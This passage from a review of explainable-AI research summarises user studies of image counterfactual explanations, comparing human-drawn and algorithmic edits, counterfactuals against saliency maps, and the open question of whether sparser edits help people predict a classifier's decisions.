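In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers viewed three retinal images at a time, two real and one edited, and tried to pick out the edited one. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The participants, a few of whom had co-written the paper, found edits made with a diffusion model 36.3% of the time. For counterfactuals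 labelled "sparse" in the paper, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%.

The heavy loss for the "sparse" method doesn't show the effect of sparsity, because the method's edits used the $l_4$ distance, the least sparse of the three, and involved no image generator. The result does support the earlier finding that a generator makes edits look realistic.

In a follow-up, five ophthalmologists looked for the disease in 20 real images and 20 diffusion edits. They were right about 81% of the real images and 78% of the edits, so they could recognise the classifier's target disease in the edits. Ilanchezian and colleagues didn't include the sparse edits in this test or ask the ophthalmologists what the classifier relied on. There seems to be no study comparing how well clinicians predict a classifier's decisions from sparser and less sparse edits.

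### What people draw themselves

People who make their own counterfactuals don't aim for the smallest edit. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. The researchers would tell students, for example, that the program had labelled a 5 as a 3, and ask them to change the image to help the program label it correctly. Half the students had to make the smallest possible changes. The researchers then ran four counterfactual algorithms on the same digits.

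The students changed the digits significantly more than three of the four algorithms did, by both $l_1$ and $l_2$ distance. The instruction to edit minimally reduced the students' changes, but they were still larger than those three algorithms' changes. The fourth algorithm, Revise, which builds its images with a generator, made larger edits than the students by $l_1$ distance and about equal ones by $l_2$. Delaney and colleagues show the distances in charts but don't state how many times larger the students' edits were.

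For each digit, the comparison used the average of all the students' drawings, which might seem to distort the result. But for $n$ drawings $x_i$ of an original $x_0$,

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-x_0\Big\|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-x_0\|,$$

so the average drawing is never further from the original than the individual drawings are on average. If anything, the comparison understates how much the students changed.

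The network's confidence was also much higher for the students' digits (0.94) than for those from the three algorithms that made small edits (0.59 to 0.66), averaged over many runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. The students had altered the digits well past the point at which the label changes.

In a pilot study with five people and 30 sketches of objects, the network had labelled a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades to the sketch, while the algorithms changed a few pixels imperceptibly. Adding rotor blades changes few concepts but more pixels than necessary. It resembles the clear change to the mouth that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues prefer to a faint change all over the face.

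However, the task and the drawing tool both encouraged large edits. Participants got no feedback on whether an edit had already corrected the label, so someone who wanted to be safe would draw a very clear 5. They had only a pen and an eraser, which can't produce the faint grey changes that an algorithm can. People may also learn more from a different kind of edit than the kind they draw for a program. Nobody tested whether the students' edits would help someone else understand the network.

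### Learning to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues tested what people could do after seeing counterfactuals by teaching 26 graduate students in machine learning to distinguish pairs of bird species. Each student did about six sessions, each with nine training photographs and five test photographs. After a wrong answer in training, one version of the lesson told students only that the answer was wrong. Another added a Grad-CAM map of the region that counted most towards the predicted species. The third highlighted the regions that the counterfactual search would swap between the two species.

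In the tests, which had no examples or feedback, students were right 71.09% of the time after the plain lessons, 74.29% after the Grad-CAM lessons and 78.77% after the counterfactual lessons. The advantage of the counterfactual lessons was significant only at the 87% confidence level over the plain lessons and 51% over the Grad-CAM lessons, below the 95% researchers usually require. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the design needed more than 100 participants. In a smaller test, nine people without knowledge of machine learning also did better with counterfactuals, scoring 72.4% compared with 61.7% without explanations.

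A larger experiment might well confirm the benefit, but it would mainly be evidence about teaching people to identify birds. The right answer in the test was the bird's true species, whatever the classifier predicted, so a student who learned to look at beaks could pass without knowing whether the classifier looks at beaks. Goyal and colleagues also didn't compare lessons that highlighted one region with lessons that highlighted several, so we can't tell from the scores whether people learn better from fewer regions.

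Other image studies are no more decisive. Delaney and colleagues describe one that tested ten conditions on 20 experts, or two per condition. In another study, with 1,150 participants, people rated their understanding of a sketch classifier's mistakes higher after seeing similar sketches from the same class, but not after seeing similar sketches from other classes. The sketches from other classes were whole drawings by other people, not edits of the participant's own sketch.

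### Finding a classifier's biases

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, came closer to testing whether people understand the classifier. They generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. In the training images, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to species, so the classifier learned to use them. Posture and background colour were unrelated to species. Participants had to say which of these five attributes were relevant to the classifier.

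The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and collected 240 complete responses. One group saw counterfactuals, in which a picture changed gradually as the classifier's score rose or fell. An invertible network produced these by turning its own internal features back into pictures, without a separate generator. Another group saw a grid of 50 unedited pictures, sorted by the classifier's score. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 62 remained in the counterfactual group and 71 in the grid group. The table shows how many answered correctly.

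| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier? | Picture grid | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference wasn't significant (p = 0.441). That doesn't prove the two methods equally good, because the study could have missed a small benefit. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size would require roughly 950 people across the two groups, instead of 133. Still, any explanation that is hard to produce should help people more than a sorted grid of pictures does, and these counterfactuals didn't clearly do so.

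The results for single attributes bear more directly on sparsity, although Sixt and colleagues hadn't registered that analysis in advance. Counterfactuals helped people find the leg position and the colour bias but made them worse at dismissing the background, and all three differences were significant. The edits had changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on a scale where the legs changed by 0.662 and the animal's colour by 0.440. Of the 21 people who noticed, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. This is the best evidence for sparse edits, because it shows real people mistaking a superfluous change for a relevant one, as Freiesleben imagined the loan applicant would when her explanation needlessly changed her gender. Removing the background change would probably have helped.

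But the same experiment shows how sparsity could do harm. Changing only the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, while changing only the colour flipped 7.1%. A method that looked for the fewest changed attributes would therefore often have moved the legs and left the colour unchanged. Participants would then have been less likely to discover the colour bias, where counterfactuals gave them their largest advantage. The edits in this experiment changed all three relevant attributes together, which is probably why they helped people find the colour bias. A sparsity penalty would discourage changing them together, as well as the unwanted change to the background, because it penalises each additional change whether or not the attribute is relevant.

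A third group saw regions that the researchers' software had highlighted as examples of automatically discovered concepts. They answered only 32.2% of the questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. This was partly because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting an animal doesn't show whether its colour or its shape matters to the classifier. Pixel masks have the same limitation, as the earlier example of hair colour and apparent sex showed.

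### Predicting a classifier's decisions

Counterfactuals did much better than saliency maps in *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022). In its experiment, 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare, predicted whether a classifier would find pneumonia in 12 chest X-rays. A slider blended each X-ray into either a counterfactual image or one of two kinds of saliency map. People shown counterfactuals predicted more accurately than people shown either kind of map, by about one and a half standard deviations.

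The task probably explains part of the size of this effect. Participants could see the explanation while predicting the classifier's decision, and a counterfactual usually shows the opposite of that decision. If moving the slider makes clear lungs cloudy, the classifier must have called the original healthy. Participants saw the classifier's answer after every X-ray, so they could learn this rule. A saliency map doesn't give this hint, because it marks important areas whether the classifier calls the lungs healthy or diseased.

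Participants' written descriptions of how the classifier worked are better evidence. The counterfactual group correctly mentioned the cloudiness of the lungs significantly more often than the groups shown either kind of saliency map. Cloudiness is a texture spread through the lungs, so a map of important places is poorly suited to showing it. Mertes and colleagues had no group without explanations and didn't vary how much of the X-ray changed. Their results favour counterfactuals over saliency maps for this classifier, but don't show whether sparse counterfactuals work better than other counterfactuals.

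### Confidence without accuracy

A small, local edit may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Because it looks precise and leaves most of the photograph intact, viewers may mistake it for a complete explanation of the decision. None of these experiments tests this for sparse edits, but related findings make the concern reasonable.

Delaney and colleagues describe a study of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactuals didn't help people predict the right answer in test cases, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that people's own ratings consistently suggest that ordinary counterfactuals help, while objective tests give mixed results. In its own experiment, counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved understanding compared with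 no explanation, but ordinary counterfactuals did not. The insulin study did not involve images, and the 2026 findings may not apply to them.

The pneumonia experiment is partly evidence against the worry, since satisfaction and accuracy rose together. The trust result is harder to interpret. People shown counterfactuals trusted the classifier significantly more than people shown one of the two kinds of map, but they had little basis for deciding how much trust it deserved. The researchers had chosen the 12 X-rays so that the classifier misclassified half of them, and the feedback gave only the classifier's answer. Sixt and colleagues tested people's knowledge of a model's biases rather than asking whether it was fit for use, partly because people in their pilot studies had judged a model fit even when they knew it was biased.

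Recent work hasn't settled this question, as no user study of image counterfactuals from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary sparsity while keeping the method fixed. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied interaction rather than the size of the edit. Its 24 participants tried mock-up explanations, including one that let them edit a picture through drop-down menus and watch the prediction change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested people's preferences among counterfactuals for credit applications and warns that closeness to the original may miss what users care about.

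Such a study could be done with existing tools. Zeng and colleagues' tests of CLEAR showed that smile edits can flip the decision equally often with a smaller or a larger mask. Researchers could show one group the smaller edits and another the larger ones, then take the edits away and ask both groups to predict the classifier's decisions on new portraits and say how sure they were. If the smaller edits made people more certain but not more accurate, the worry would be justified.
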